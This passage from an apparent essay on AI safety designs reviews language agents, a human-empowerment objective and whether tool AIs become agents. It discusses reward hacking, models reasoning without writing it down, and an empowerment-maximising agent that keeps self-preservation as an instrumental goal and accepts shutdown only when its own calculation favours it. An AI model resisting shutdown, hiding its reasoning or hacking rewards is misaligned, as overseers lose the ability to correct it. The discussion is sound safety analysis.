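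Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defended a different structure, the *language agent*, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to reason about them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that designers can state its goal in words instead of writing a reward function, that it has less opportunity to learn a wrong goal because its goal is a sentence in its memory, and that people can read its plans.

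This case was stronger in 2023, when many developers just put such a program around a language model. Since then, they have trained models with reinforcement learning on long sequences of actions. This training brings back reward hacking and learned goals, so the goal written in the agent's memory no longer determines what it will pursue. Extra compute can make plans more detailed, but it can also let a model reason more without writing its reasoning down. To keep the original advantages, developers would have to avoid training on outcomes and give up much of the recent progress on long tasks.

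### Human power as the objective

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) keeps the agent but replaces its objective. The agent tries to preserve and increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It needs only a world model and a model of how people would behave given various goals.

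For each person and each possible goal, C is the probability that the person would achieve the goal, with a discount for delay. A person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Someone who can be sure of achieving either of two goals has a power of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.25), or 0 bits. The square therefore gives more credit for a few reliable options than for many doubtful ones. The power of a group is

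P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

where ξ sets how much extra weight weaker people get. If ξ is 1, a surgeon has 10 bits and a porter has 1, giving the porter another bit raises P by about 1. Giving it to the surgeon raises P by about 0.001. The full objective also covers future power and uncertainty, and the agent chooses higher-scoring actions more often instead of always choosing the best one.

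Heitzig and Potham expect such an agent to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, because these preserve what people are able to do. For example, the parcel robot would have a reason to leave the staff lift free. But they also expect the agent to protect itself from harm, presumably because a working agent helps people achieve their goals. Self-preservation therefore remains an instrumental goal, and the robot would accept shutdown only if the power staff get from a working off switch outweighs the help they would lose.

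A better world model would help the agent estimate people's options, but a stronger search could also exploit mistakes in those estimates. If the robot's model omits the fact that a patient can't climb stairs, the robot may clear the staircase and count every floor as accessible to her. The design also doesn't directly consider what people want, so unlocking the door to the roof counts as increasing a patient's options, just as bringing her lunch does. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that an agent can still be useful while ignoring people's actual goals, and they leave the experiments to a companion paper.

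### Whether tools turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that advanced AI could work like a map program, which shows a driver the best route but doesn't drive the car. Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would be under pressure to become agents.

The first is economic. Suppose a system takes 10 seconds to recommend an action and a nurse takes two minutes to read the recommendation and carry it out. Together they complete about 28 actions an hour. If the system acted on its own, it would complete 360. An organisation that removes the nurse gains speed and saves her wages, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same.

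Gwern's second reason is that agents should become more intelligent. A system that only learns from the data it receives can't choose an informative experiment, request a missing example or decide which part of a problem needs more thought. These are all choices of action, which reinforcement learning can improve. Even a developer who only wanted accurate predictions might therefore end up training an agent.

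Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer to the second reason. Scientist AI could rank possible experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty between theories, and people could decide which ones to run. This requires no preference about the results. A system can also learn to choose its own calculations while its training depends only on a fixed dataset. Such choices are actions in Gwern's sense, but the training doesn't reward the system for changing the outside world. Bengio and colleagues also point to protein-structure prediction as a scientific advance that did not need an agent.

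This answer is promising for science, where a few well-chosen experiments may be worth waiting for. It is less convincing for tasks such as repairing software, where language models have improved greatly by trying actions and learning from the results. It also doesn't remove the economic pressure to build agents, since a better predictor is also a better component for an agent. Drexler argues that customers want particular tasks done and can buy a service for each, but the growing use of agents for long tasks suggests that many will pay for one system to manage the whole job.

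Bengio and colleagues accept that technical design alone can't prevent people from turning predictors into agents, and they also call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. If those rules applied to everyone, a hospital that kept its nurse in the loop would work somewhat more slowly, but it would not be at a disadvantage to a competitor that had removed its own.
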